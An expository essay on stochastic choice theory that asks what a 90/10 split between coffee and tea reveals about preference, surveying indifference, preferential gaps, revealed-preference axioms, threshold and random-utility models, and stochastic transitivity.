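# What a 90/10 split between coffee and tea reveals: inferring preferences from stochastic choice

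## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Economists, psychologists and philosophers use choice theory to study how agents select among options and what those selections show about their preferences. People often choose differently when offered the same options again, although the theory's textbook agent does not. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) cites studies from 1969 to 2017 in which individuals chose differently in apparently identical situations, even when very little time passed between choices. Such choice is stochastic, meaning that an observer can at most give the probability that a person will choose each option.

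In the simplest case, a host offers an agent a coffee and a tea, and the agent takes one. The host makes this offer 100 times in total, and the agent takes coffee 90 times and tea 10 times. Does the agent prefer coffee?

An agent who simply prefers coffee, and acts on that preference, should choose coffee all 100 times. The ten choices of tea therefore need an explanation, and the available explanations imply different preferences.

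### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing against another by its own standards. Strict preference and indifference are usually defined from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. The agent strictly prefers coffee to tea (coffee ≻ tea) if coffee is at least as good as tea and tea is not at least as good as coffee. The agent is indifferent between them (coffee ~ tea) if each is at least as good as the other.

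Economists normally impose two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, of any two drinks, one is at least as good as the other, so an agent comparing coffee and tea must prefer one or be indifferent. Transitivity requires that if coffee is at least as good as tea, and tea is at least as good as juice, then coffee is at least as good as juice. A relation that meets both conditions is a ranking with ties allowed.

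Both conditions have critics. The standard objection to transitivity uses a line of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the second with one grain, the third with two, and so on. The agent cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so seems to be indifferent between each pair. Yet the agent clearly prefers the first cup to the last, which is impossible if indifference is transitive. Someone who cannot tell two cups apart will presumably pick between them haphazardly, so haphazard picking need not mean an exact tie.

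Completeness fails when the agent has a preferential gap, meaning that the agent neither ranks one drink above the other nor ranks them as equal. Sometimes the gap exists because the agent has never tried this tea, and a sip would resolve it. In other cases, the agent cannot compare the drinks' advantages on one scale. Coffee wakes the agent up and tea is calming, and there may be no fact about how much calm is worth how much wakefulness.

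A gap and an exact tie can look the same from outside, since in both cases the agent has no reason to insist on one cup. We can tell them apart with a sweetening, a version of an option that the agent ranks slightly higher than the original. Suppose the host adds a biscuit to the coffee, and the agent strictly prefers coffee with a biscuit to coffee alone. If coffee and tea were exactly tied, then by transitivity the agent would prefer coffee with a biscuit to tea. If there is a gap between coffee and tea, the agent may still have no preference between coffee with a biscuit and tea.

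Mandler (2025) expresses the distinction between indifference and a gap in terms of trades. Two options are indifferent when exactly the same options rank above both and exactly the same options rank below both. Mandler shows that this is equivalent to saying that swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless series of trades into one that leaves the agent worse off. When there is a gap between the options, such a swap can have that effect. Suppose the agent holds the coffee with a biscuit, swaps it for the tea, and then swaps the tea for the plain coffee. Neither swap goes against a strict preference, but the agent ends up with a drink that it ranks below the one it started with.

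### Reading a ranking off choices

So far, nothing connects the agent's internal ranking to the cups the agent picks up. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a connection in 1938. Earlier economists had explained choices by the pleasure that goods give. Vilfredo Pareto had argued that social scientists should keep to the order in which people rank things, because nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately. Samuelson wanted to go further and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states. Economists have mostly not followed him that far, and philosophers still argue over whether a preference could be nothing more than a pattern of choice. Researchers still infer preferences from choices without settling that question.

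A menu is the set of options available on one occasion of choice. A choice function, in the narrow sense, assigns to each menu the one option that the agent takes from it. A choice correspondence assigns to each menu the set of options that the agent has not ruled out, which may have more than one member. (Philosophers often use "choice function" for both.) If the agent chooses X from some menu that also contains Y, we infer that X is at least as good as Y for the agent. If the agent also never chooses Y from a menu that contains X, we infer that the preference for X is strict.

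The rule is useful only if the agent's choices are consistent in the sense defined by the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent ever chooses X when Y is available, then whenever both are available and it is willing to choose Y, it must also be willing to choose X.

An agent choosing among coffee, tea and juice picks coffee whenever it is available, and tea when the menu is only tea and juice. These choices are consistent with each other and reveal the ranking coffee, then tea, then juice. If the agent instead picked tea from all three drinks, but still picked coffee when the menu was only coffee and tea, no ranking could produce both choices, because coffee would have to rank both above and below tea.

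Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom holds exactly when two simpler conditions both hold. Under condition alpha, an option that is choosable from a menu must remain choosable when other options are removed. The agent who switches to tea when juice appears breaks alpha, since tea is choosable from three drinks but not from two. Under condition beta, if two options are both choosable from a menu, then after other options are added, either both must remain choosable or neither can.

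Beta is the condition that a preferential gap violates. Suppose the agent will choose any option that no other available option beats. If the menu is plain coffee and tea, with a gap between them, it will take either. When the coffee with a biscuit is added, the agent will no longer take plain coffee, because the coffee with a biscuit beats it, but it will still take tea, because nothing on the menu beats tea. Beta fails because only one of the two drinks that were both acceptable is still acceptable, even though the agent has never acted against a strict preference.

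Schenone (2023) describes a theorem that goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and to Sen as foundational. A choice correspondence satisfies the weak axiom if and only if some complete and transitive ranking rationalises it. A ranking rationalises the choices if, from every menu, the agent chooses exactly the options that nothing else on the menu beats. If the choices satisfy the axiom, an observer can therefore recover a whole ranking from them alone.

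The theorem assumes that the observer has described the options correctly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor hurries home. The visitor chose tea over going home from the smaller menu and going home over tea from the larger one, which violates the weak axiom. But the visitor had learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine, so "staying for tea" was no longer the same option, and there is nothing odd about the visitor's preferences.

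The 100 cups raise a different problem for this framework, because the agent sometimes takes coffee and sometimes takes tea from the same menu. If the observer treats each occasion as a complete record of what the agent would choose, the first coffee reveals a strict preference for coffee and the first tea reveals the opposite, which violates the weak axiom. The observer can avoid the violation by recording both drinks as choosable, but then each is at least as good as the other, and the agent counts as indifferent. A 50/50 split, or a single tea in a thousand offers, would give the same result, because a choice correspondence records which options the agent would choose from a menu but not how often the agent chooses each one.

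### From choices to choice probabilities

A stochastic choice function does have room for them. For every menu S and every option x it gives a number P(x, S) between 0 and 1, the choice probability of x from S. The numbers for the options on a menu add up to 1, and anything not on the menu gets 0. In the coffee case

P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) = 0.9 and P(tea, {coffee, tea}) = 0.1.

An agent who always makes the same choice from the same menu is the special case in which every number is 0 or 1.

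The split between coffee and tea is only a small part of such a function. Adding juice as a third drink gives three pairs and one menu of three. Each pair has one free probability and the menu of three has two, so the full function has five, and the 100 cups help estimate only one of them. Many disagreements about what the split means are about the other four, or about what happens when the host sweetens a drink.

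Even that one number is an estimate, because the observer sees a frequency, 90 in 100, and infers a probability from it. If the choices are independent and the probability of coffee stays constant, 9 coffees in only 10 offers would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 99.7% for that probability. Johns Hopkins' *Practice Problems (Confidence Intervals for Proportions)* has the same calculation for 9 out of 10 patients responding to a treatment. The lower end, 0.555, is the probability at which 9 or more coffees would occur 2.5% of the time (0.0222 for exactly nine plus 0.0028 for ten). The upper end is the probability at which 9 or fewer would be equally rare.

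The method comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934). Scholz (2007) explains in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions* that "exact", for the one-sided bounds, refers to their minimum chance of covering the true value. For 90 coffees in 100 offers, the method gives an interval of about 82% to 95%. Ten offers with the same split only just rule out an agent who flips a fair coin. A hundred rule it out easily, but they do not distinguish an agent who takes coffee five times in six from one who takes it nineteen times in twenty.

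Observing more cups would make the interval as narrow as we want, but it would not explain why the agent sometimes chooses tea. From here on, we therefore assume that the probability of choosing coffee is exactly 0.9 and that the observer knows it. Any remaining doubt about the agent's preference is then not due to sample size.

### What "identical conditions" can mean

The host made the same offer 100 times, but "the same" can be read more or less strictly. At a minimum, every offer has the same menu of one coffee and one tea, made the same way. A stricter reading adds that the agent has the same information each time, so it hasn't learned between offers, for instance, that the milk is off. An even stricter reading adds that the agent's internal state is the same.

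Thirst alone violates the strictest reading, because an agent who has just had four coffees is not in the same state as before the first. Such bodily changes are associated with changes in behaviour, as blood sugar is with eating. A wish for variety also violates it, though less obviously. Suppose an agent chooses nine coffees, then a tea, and keeps repeating that sequence. The totals are still 90 and 10, but the choices are not random, and anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict every cup. The confidence intervals above would not apply either, because the draws are not independent.

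One could repair the description by treating "tea after nine coffees" and "tea after a tea" as different options. That is reasonable here, but if every difference in history makes a new option, the agent never faces the same menu twice, so there is no choice frequency to interpret.

Requiring the conditions to be exactly the same causes another difficulty. If the agent's choice follows from its complete state and surroundings, then repeating them exactly would produce the same cup every time, and the probability of 0.9 would become 1 or 0. In 1977, Charles Manski built an account of choice probabilities on this idea, in which the agent's choice is deterministic and the randomness reflects only the observer's ignorance. According to Ok and Tserenjigmid, many economists favour this view, while psychologists tend to hold that choice itself is probabilistic.

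Suppose the agent takes tea exactly when it has slept badly, which happens on 10 mornings in 100. The host knows nothing about the agent's sleep and correctly assigns coffee a probability of 0.9. A housemate who knows how the agent slept assigns coffee a probability of 1 after a good night and 0 after a bad one, and is also correct. The housemate can predict every cup but still may not know what the agent prefers, because bad sleep might make tea more attractive or might make the agent clumsy, so that it reaches for the wrong cup. Manski's reading attributes the randomness to the observer's lack of information, but it does not settle what the agent prefers.

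In the coffee case, "identical conditions" means that the menu and the agent's information stay fixed, its internal state stays fixed as far as the observer can check, and earlier cups don't influence later ones. This definition excludes changes in thirst and the every-tenth-cup routine, but something unobserved may still vary.

### One agent or a hundred

The same numbers could come from a different experiment, in which the host makes one offer to each of 100 people and 90 take coffee. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Stochastic Choice*, separate the two interpretations. In one, the observer knows the distribution of choices across a population but has no data on individuals, like someone who knows how many customers bought Italian wine in one shop and French cheese in another, but not whether any customer bought both. In the other, a single individual literally randomises, and the observer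 watches long enough to work out the probabilities.

The same mathematics applies in both cases, but 0.9 means something different in each. The population might consist of 90 people who always take coffee and 10 who always take tea, in which case everyone's preference is clear. Or it might consist of 100 people who each take coffee with probability 0.9. One round of offers isn't enough to distinguish these populations, but a second could be, because everyone in the first population would repeat their choice, while only about 82% of the second would (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

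Variation in one agent's choices is easy to confuse with variation across a population because the same models are used for both. Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, describes how this happened with random utility models, in which the ranking itself varies at random. Jacob Marschak introduced them in 1960 for one person who chooses repeatedly from the same set. Daniel McFadden later recast them as models of a population, for what Batley regards as pragmatic reasons, because economists were more interested in markets than in individuals and had data on markets. A good fit to a population's choices is therefore weak evidence about what goes on in one agent who wavers, which is the case considered here.

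### Five answers

Five answers to that question have serious support.

- The agent has no strict preference between coffee and tea, because an agent with a strict preference would take the better drink every time.
- The agent prefers coffee, because coffee is what it chooses more often, and the teas are errors, noise or the occasional experiment.
- The agent prefers coffee on most occasions and tea on the others, and the split reflects how often each preference is in force.
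- The agent wants the mixture itself, and would rather leave the cup to chance at these odds than be sure of either drink.
- The frequencies show nothing about preference until something ties the agent's choices to an evaluation, that is, to its own comparison of the two drinks.

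## The view that any mixing shows the absence of a strict preference

Suppose the agent ranks coffee above tea. It knows which cup is which, both are free, and nothing stops it from taking the one it likes better. Then each of the ten times it chose tea, it took the drink it ranked lower and gained nothing in return. An agent that acts on its ranking wouldn't do this even once. So tea must have been acceptable to the agent while coffee was available, and coffee can't have ranked above it.

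The 90 coffees don't count against this argument, because an agent with no preference between the drinks still has to take one, and it can take coffee any number of times. Savage (1972) likewise argues in *Foundations of Statistics* that if a person regards two acts as equivalent, we should infer nothing from a single choice between them. Choosing coffee 99 times in 100 therefore doesn't establish a strict preference for it, and the one choice of tea is enough to rule that preference out.

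In *Inferential Choice Theory*, Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) find this view implicit in a standard graduate textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green. The textbook suggests thinking of an agent's choice set as the options we would see it choose if it faced the same menu repeatedly. After 90 coffees and 10 teas, that set contains both drinks, so an agent with a complete ranking must be indifferent between them.

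People report ties quite often when an experiment lets them, which suggests that exact ties are not too rare to explain much. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift-card pairs and let them tick as many options as they wanted. One menu determined each person's reward, and anyone who had ticked everything on it got one of its options at random, so a person with a favourite had a reason not to tick everything. On menus of two, participants ticked both options about 16% of the time. The choices of 100 participants came close to maximising a ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie.

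Bouacida, who paid participants a little extra for each additional option they chose, also found widespread indifference. The payment may have inflated the result, because someone with a faint preference might give it up for the money. A person with a preferential gap might also tick both options, so the ticks alone don't show that the options were exactly tied.

### Choice "induced by indifference"

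Ok and Tserenjigmid turn the view into a test that an observer can apply to a whole stochastic choice function. They call such a function "induced by indifference" if there is a complete and transitive ranking such that, for every menu S and every option x in it,

P(x, S) > 0 if and only if no option in S ranks above x.

The agent never chooses anything ranked below the top, and it has some chance of choosing each option tied for the top. The definition doesn't limit how large or small that chance is, so an agent may break a tie between coffee and tea evenly or at 90/10, and may break the same tie differently when juice is also on the menu.

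If any ranking fits, only one does, and the observer can read it off the pairs:

coffee ≻ tea if and only if P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) = 1

coffee ~ tea if and only if 0 < P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) < 1.

On this view, an agent that chooses coffee 90% of the time is indifferent between coffee and tea, as it would be at 50% or 99.9%. (Some proposals for AI agents that accept being shut down define a lack of preference in a similar way.) An agent that was really indifferent but always broke the tie in favour of coffee would count as preferring coffee, because it would never take tea.

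Indifference can't induce every stochastic choice function. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that it induces one exactly when the function satisfies two conditions, which adapt Sen's alpha and beta by replacing "choosable" with "chosen with positive probability".

The stochastic Chernoff axiom corresponds to alpha. If an option is chosen from a menu with positive probability, it must still have positive probability when other options are removed. An agent that sometimes takes tea from a menu of coffee, tea and juice must also sometimes take tea when juice is removed. This is much weaker than regularity, which would also forbid the probability of tea from falling. The Chernoff axiom allows that probability to fall from one half to one in a thousand, but not to zero.

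Suppose the agent sometimes takes tea when the only alternative is coffee, and sometimes takes coffee from a larger menu that also contains tea. The stochastic beta axiom requires that it sometimes take tea from the larger menu too.

The proof considers, for each menu, the set of options chosen with positive probability. The two conditions guarantee that these sets satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, and the ranking then follows from the theorem of Arrow and Sen.

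### Three patterns with three drinks

Ok and Tserenjigmid illustrate the test with three patterns of choice, which are easier to follow with drinks in place of their letters.

In one pattern, the agent splits evenly between coffee and tea, and always takes either of them over juice. When all three drinks are available, it takes coffee half the time, tea half the time and juice never. This pattern passes the test and gives the ranking most people would guess, with coffee and tea tied above juice.

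Suppose instead that the agent takes coffee over tea 99% of the time, whether or not there is juice. This function also passes and gives exactly the same ranking, but Ok and Tserenjigmid find it hard to imagine that this agent is indifferent. They concede that its way of breaking ties might heavily favour coffee, but they find it more plausible that the agent strictly prefers coffee and that the rare choices of tea are due to mistakes or changing moods.

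The remaining pattern violates the stochastic beta axiom, just as the agent with a preferential gap violated beta. The menu items are now tea, plain coffee and coffee with a biscuit. The agent splits evenly between tea and plain coffee, and evenly between tea and coffee with a biscuit, but always takes coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee. From all three, it takes tea half the time and coffee with a biscuit half the time. A complete ranking would have to tie tea with both coffees while putting one coffee above the other, which is impossible if the ranking is transitive. The natural explanation is a preferential gap between tea and each of the coffees.

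An agent that fails the test must be randomising for some reason other than indifference. Passing doesn't show that indifference is the reason, which is why Ok and Tserenjigmid call their condition necessary but not sufficient. An agent that chooses every option in every menu with positive probability passes automatically, because the observer can treat all the options as tied. The Luce rule, under which an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to a positive weight, therefore always passes. Such an agent might choose coffee over tea 9,999 times in 10,000 and still count as indifferent between them.

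### Sweetening one of the drinks

The biscuit pattern fails the test only because the test requires a complete ranking. If we drop completeness and keep the rest of the definition, the agent may take any option that nothing else on the menu beats, including options it can't compare. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that a weaker condition then replaces the stochastic beta axiom. The agent must sometimes choose an option from a menu if it sometimes chooses that option over each of the options it takes from the menu, when offered only those two. The agent never chooses plain coffee over coffee with a biscuit, so never choosing plain coffee from the menu of three no longer violates the condition.

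Here again, indifference between two options and the lack of any preference between them can produce the same choices. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, notes that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if we assume that preferences are complete, and that inferring them is more complicated without that assumption.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, argue that an observer may still be able to use choices to tell the two apart. In the version that Ok and Tserenjigmid adopt, as in Mandler's definition, coffee and tea are tied only if the same options rank above each and the same options rank below each. In the third pattern, coffee with a biscuit ranks above plain coffee but not above tea, so plain coffee and tea are not tied, and there is a gap between them.

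The host can apply this to the original agent. First the host offers a choice between coffee with a biscuit and plain coffee, to check that the agent always takes the biscuit. Then the host offers a choice between coffee with a biscuit and tea. If coffee and tea were tied, the split should now go from 90/10 to 100/0. If the agent still sometimes takes tea, the drinks were not tied.

Savage had already described a version of this test, in which the tester adds an arbitrarily small bonus to one of two acts and sees whether the person now chooses it. Savage was not fully satisfied with it as a definition of indifference, because it assumes that the tester knows what counts as a small bonus. If the host adds a whole cake to the coffee, for example, the agent may stop choosing tea even though there was a gap. Continued mixing is therefore good evidence against a tie, but an end to the mixing is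 evidence for a tie only if the bonus was small.

The observer also needs the improved drink to be among the options. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) points out that this way of separating ties from gaps puts no extra restriction on choices if we only want a ranking that explains them. When no available option distinguishes coffee from tea, the method labels them as tied. If they are the only two drinks on offer, it will always classify a 90/10 split as indifference, whatever the agent thinks of them.

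Adding the biscuit to the tea is also useful, because it is the harder test of a tie for an agent that usually takes coffee. The table shows what three possible agents would do.

| The agent | Coffee with biscuit or tea | Coffee or tea with biscuit | Coffee with biscuit or plain coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| is indifferent, with a habit of taking coffee | always coffee with biscuit | always tea with biscuit | always coffee with biscuit |
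| has a gap that a biscuit does not close | mixes | mixes | always coffee with biscuit |
| prefers coffee by more than a biscuit is worth, but sometimes errs | mostly coffee with biscuit | mostly coffee | mostly coffee with biscuit |

Adding one biscuit to the tea should make the indifferent agent go from taking tea 10% of the time to taking it every time. If the agent still mostly takes coffee, it was not indifferent, and either of the other two descriptions might be right. The last column helps to tell those two apart, although an agent that sometimes errs between coffee and tea may rarely err on a choice as easy as a biscuit or no biscuit.

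Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, describe a similar test with money, an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva that used lists of choices between a sure payment and a lottery. Participants could take either one or randomise between them. One option improved from row to row, like adding another biscuit each time, so a standard expected-utility maximiser would randomise on at most one row. More than 70% of participants randomised on two or more. This suggests that most of them were not at an exact tie, although people who positively wanted to randomise would have behaved the same way.

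Savage considered allowing for incomparable options and conjectured that it would prove "a blind alley". The evidence since then is mixed. Bouacida found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the participants' choice correspondences than complete rankings did.

### Luce's cups

Savage's worry about the size of the bonus suggests that the host should use smaller and smaller improvements, such as half a biscuit and then a crumb. At some point the agent will stop noticing them. It may then keep mixing because it can't tell the options apart, even though it has a ranking of how sweet it likes its coffee.

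Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory of preference around this limit. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, reproduces Luce's version of the row of increasingly sweet coffees. The row has 401 cups, from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker prefers one cube to five but, as with the grains of sugar, has a preference only between cups that are far enough apart.

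Luce's solution keeps a single scale of value and adds a threshold. As later formalised by Scott and Suppes, for a finite set of options, the rule is

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where u is the value of an option and δ is the smallest difference that the agent can't be relied on to miss. Say that value falls by 1 from each cup to the next, and that δ is 20. The agent may then choose either cup when offered cups 0 and 15, and likewise with cups 15 and 30. But it always takes cup 0 over cup 30.

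In the ordering that Ok and Tserenjigmid derive from Luce's idea, even neighbouring cups are not tied. The agent ranks cup 0 above cup 21, because they differ by 21, but it doesn't rank cup 1 above cup 21. Cup 21 therefore separates cups 0 and 1, just as the biscuit separated plain coffee from tea. This makes the relation between the two cups a gap in the sense used here, though it comes from a limited sense of taste rather than difficulty weighing calm against wakefulness.

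This could also explain the third pattern. If plain coffee has a value of 0, tea 15 and coffee with a biscuit 30, and δ is still 20, the agent mixes between tea and either coffee but always chooses coffee with a biscuit over plain coffee. The pattern is the same as before, even though all three options have values on a single scale. Adding one biscuit therefore can't distinguish this agent from one that finds coffee and tea incomparable.

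Suppose an agent always takes coffee with one biscuit over plain coffee, and always takes coffee with two biscuits over coffee with one. On the threshold rule, each biscuit must then add more than δ, so coffee with two biscuits is worth over 2δ more than plain coffee. But if the agent also mixes between tea and plain coffee, and between tea and coffee with two biscuits, then tea is at most δ above plain coffee and coffee with two biscuits is at most δ above tea. Coffee with two biscuits would then be at most 2δ above plain coffee, which is a contradiction. An agent that keeps mixing between tea and all three coffees therefore doesn't have a single scale with a fixed threshold.

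The threshold rule also doesn't predict how often the agent picks each option when the difference is too small to notice. Duffy and Smith tested whether a region of indifference could have a fixed edge. They asked 113 people to choose the longer of two lines, and in half the trials participants could let a coin flip decide. Each person saw each pair five times with the coin available. Participants used the coin at least once for a given pair in 518 cases, but used it all five times in only three of those cases. If these people had thresholds, the thresholds changed from trial to trial.

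### The difference between 90/10 and 50/50

The main objection to this view is that it treats very different agents as the same. An agent that takes coffee 99 times in 100, one that takes tea 99 times in 100, and one that splits evenly all count as indifferent. On this view, a host who could stock only one drink would have no reason to stock coffee for the first agent and tea for the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same objection to the textbook reading. They argue that an option an agent takes from a pair with probability 0.001 probably doesn't belong in the agent's choice set.

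The line experiment shows how informative choice frequencies can be. Duffy and Smith paid participants more for choosing longer lines and told them that one line in each pair was longer. In the trials without the coin, participants picked the longer line 50% of the time when the lines differed by one pixel, 74% at seven pixels, 91% at fifteen and 99% at thirty. At fifteen pixels, the longer line paid $10 and the shorter one $5. If we applied the view mechanically to these pooled choices, we would conclude from the 91/9 split that people were indifferent between $10 and $5.

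A defender can fairly reply that those participants had misjudged the lines. They wanted the $10 but didn't know which line paid it, whereas the agent in the coffee case knows which cup holds the tea. Pooled data also can't show that any one participant had a 91/9 split. But the experiment does show that a lopsided split can arise when one option is clearly better by the choosers' own standards. To rule that out in the coffee case, the defender has to assume that the agent makes no mistakes, not even clumsy ones such as reaching for the wrong cup.

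The defender can also reply that an agent with no strict preference still needs some way of choosing, and that it need not pick each drink equally often. Perhaps the host usually puts the coffee on the right and the agent usually takes the cup on the right, which is easy to check by swapping the cups. A habit of choosing coffee when in doubt is harder to detect, and it may seem to be just a slight preference.

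Such a habit still differs from a ranking. An indifferent agent will switch to tea after any improvement in the tea that it notices, however small, while an agent that ranks coffee higher will switch only once the improvement outweighs coffee's advantage. An indifferent agent's habits could also lead it to choose coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, each 90% of the time, without any inconsistency in its preferences. If we read those three majorities as preferences, they form a cycle, which no ranking can contain.

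Indifference combined with a lopsided habit is a coherent explanation of the 90/10 split, and the sweetened tea gives a way to test it. Without that test, the explanation is too easy to reach, because some habit would fit any split. The habit becomes less believable as the split becomes more extreme, but no split is extreme enough to rule the view out.

Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a rule that does have such a point. They count an option as choosable if its probability is at least λ times that of the most likely option on the menu, where the analyst picks λ. With λ close to 0, tea is choosable even if the agent rarely drinks it. With λ equal to 1, only the most frequent choice counts, which they consider too strict because it would exclude an option that the agent takes 49% of the time. In the coffee case, tea is one ninth as likely as coffee, so the agent counts as indifferent if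 λ is 1/9 or less and as preferring coffee if λ is higher. They suggest a higher λ when choices are noisy, for instance because people are rushed or have little at stake. An analyst who thinks the agent was rushed will therefore conclude that it prefers coffee, while one who thinks it chose carefully may conclude from the same 100 cups that it has no preference.

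## The view that the more frequent choice is the preferred one

People sometimes take an option that is worse by their own standards. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes an experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) in which 21 students made thousands of choices between simple lotteries. In some pairs one lottery dominated the other, meaning that nobody who wanted money had any reason to take the worse one. The students still took it 4% or 5% of the time. They probably misread the screen or weren't paying attention, since they are unlikely to have been indifferent between more money and less.

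If the ten teas are slips of this kind, the agent may prefer coffee and still take tea one time in ten. An observer can then infer the preference from the split under two assumptions. The first is that the agent takes the better drink more often than the worse one. The second is that it makes fewer errors as the difference in value between the drinks grows. Both held in Duffy and Smith's experiment with lines. If both also hold for drinks, the agent prefers whichever one it takes more than half the time.

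### From weights to drinks

This idea comes from the study of perception. In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner published experiments on how well people can tell two lifted weights apart. People made more mistakes when the weights were similar, so the frequency of mistakes could measure how far apart two sensations were.

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned the idea into a general model of comparison in 1927. As Yellott (1977) sets it out in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, each option has a constant value u, and a random error disturbs that value on each occasion. The agent takes coffee if

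u(coffee) + X > u(tea) + Y,

where X and Y are independent errors from the same distribution. The probability of coffee then depends only on the gap between the two values:

P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) = D(u(coffee) − u(tea)),

where D(z) is the probability that Y − X is less than z. Because both errors come from the same distribution, their difference is as likely to favour one drink as the other, so D(0) is one half. It follows that the agent takes coffee more than half the time exactly when coffee has the higher value.

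No instrument can measure a drink's value to the agent as scales measure weight, so an observer has to infer the values from the choices they are supposed to explain. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1958 when this is possible. Roughly, if the agent chooses coffee over tea more reliably than it chooses juice over water, it must also choose coffee over juice more reliably than tea over water. When choices meet that condition and the options are varied enough, an observer can infer from the frequencies both which drinks rank higher and which gaps in value are larger.

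Luce, whose cups of coffee appeared in the last section, took a different route in 1959 and began with the choice probabilities themselves. Luce's axiom requires the ratio between the chances of coffee and tea to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If no probability is 0 or 1, this holds exactly when every option has a positive weight v such that

P(x, S) = v(x) / (the sum of the weights of all the options in S).

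Thurstone tentatively assumed that errors were normally distributed. Holman and Marley found that his model produces exactly Luce's rule if the errors instead have a double exponential distribution, which looks like a bell curve with one tail longer than the other. Yellott proved that no other distribution of independent errors produces Luce's rule for menus of three as well as pairs.

### What a 90% share of coffee implies

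Under Luce's rule, the weights of coffee and tea are in the ratio 9 to 1. If we write each weight as the exponential of a value, we get the logit form,

P(coffee, {coffee, tea}) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(coffee) − u(tea))) = 0.9,

and the gap in value is ln 9, or about 2.20.

If Thurstone's normal errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2. Because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28, the gap divided by √2 must equal 1.28, so the gap is about 1.81. The errors in the logit form are more spread out, so the two answers are closer when measured in standard deviations of a single error. The gap is then 1.71 under the logit form and 1.81 under Thurstone's.

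A tremble model instead attributes the tea choices to lapses of attention. The agent always prefers coffee, but on a fraction ε of occasions its attention lapses and it takes either cup with equal probability. Its overall probability of taking coffee is 1 − ε/2, which is 0.9 when ε is 0.2. Over 100 offers, on average, the agent chooses coffee on purpose 80 times and picks at random 20 times, getting ten coffees and ten teas.

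If the error rate is constant, the 90/10 split shows which drink the agent prefers but not how strongly. An agent that chooses at random on 20% of occasions, and otherwise takes the drink it prefers, would choose coffee 90% of the time whether the alternative was tea or something it hated. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, judge a constant error rate inadequate in most circumstances, mainly for this sort of reason.

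### The gap and the noise

In Thurstone's model, the gap of 1.81 is measured in units of noise. Multiplying both the gap and the errors by ten leaves every choice probability the same. Yellott proves this for normal errors of any variance, including correlated errors. Errors are correlated if, for example, cold weather makes every hot drink more attractive. The shared part of the error then cancels when the agent compares coffee with tea. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, a gap of about 0.91 would produce the same 90/10 split.

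How often an agent chooses an option depends on both how strong its preference is and how reliably it chooses what it prefers. An agent that takes coffee 90% of the time may have a weak preference and rarely slip, or a strong preference and slip often.

Adding biscuits can help separate strength of preference from noise. Suppose one agent prefers coffee to tea by one biscuit's worth, while another prefers it by five biscuits' worth but has five times as much noise. Both take coffee 90% of the time. If the tea now comes with a biscuit, the first agent splits evenly, because the two options are worth the same to it. The second still takes coffee about 85% of the time under the logit form. The number of biscuits that brings the split to 50/50 measures the preference in biscuits, provided that each biscuit adds the same value and doesn't change the noise.

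The condition about noise can fail. Butler and colleagues tested whether an option adds the same amount of noise to every comparison, as the basic version of Fechner's model assumes. They had 138 people choose repeatedly between each of two bets and a series of steadily better alternatives. The risky bet offered a 25% chance of £40, and the safer bet offered a 90% chance of £10 (65% for some participants). The more gradually people abandon a bet as the alternative improves, the more noise there is in the comparison.

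The risky bet looked noisier than the safer one when each was compared with sure sums of £4 to £10, but the safer bet looked noisier when the alternatives were even riskier lotteries, with a 10% to 25% chance of £60. No fixed amount of noise for each bet can produce both results. The data fit a later variant of Fechner's model in which the noise depends on the pair of options, but they also fit a model in which people's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next.

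### Adding a third drink

An observer can also test these models by checking whether the frequencies for different pairs fit together. Suppose the agent takes coffee over tea 90% of the time and tea over water 80% of the time. If it has a stable ranking, it should usually take coffee over water. He and Natenzon define three versions of this requirement, which apply whenever P(x, {x, y}) and P(y, {y, z}) are both at least one half:

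- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, {x, z}) to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be higher than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger of the two, and strictly higher if both are above one half.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires the agent to choose coffee over water at least 50% of the time, the moderate version more than 80%, and the strong version more than 90%. If the weak version fails, the majority choices don't form a ranking and may run in a cycle.

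Under Luce's rule, odds multiply. If a person chooses coffee over tea by 9 to 1 and tea over water by 4 to 1, they must choose coffee over water by 36 to 1, or about 97% of the time. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus* generalizes this check by showing that Luce's rule fits a set of choices if and only if the product of the choice frequencies around every cycle of overlapping menus is the same in both directions.

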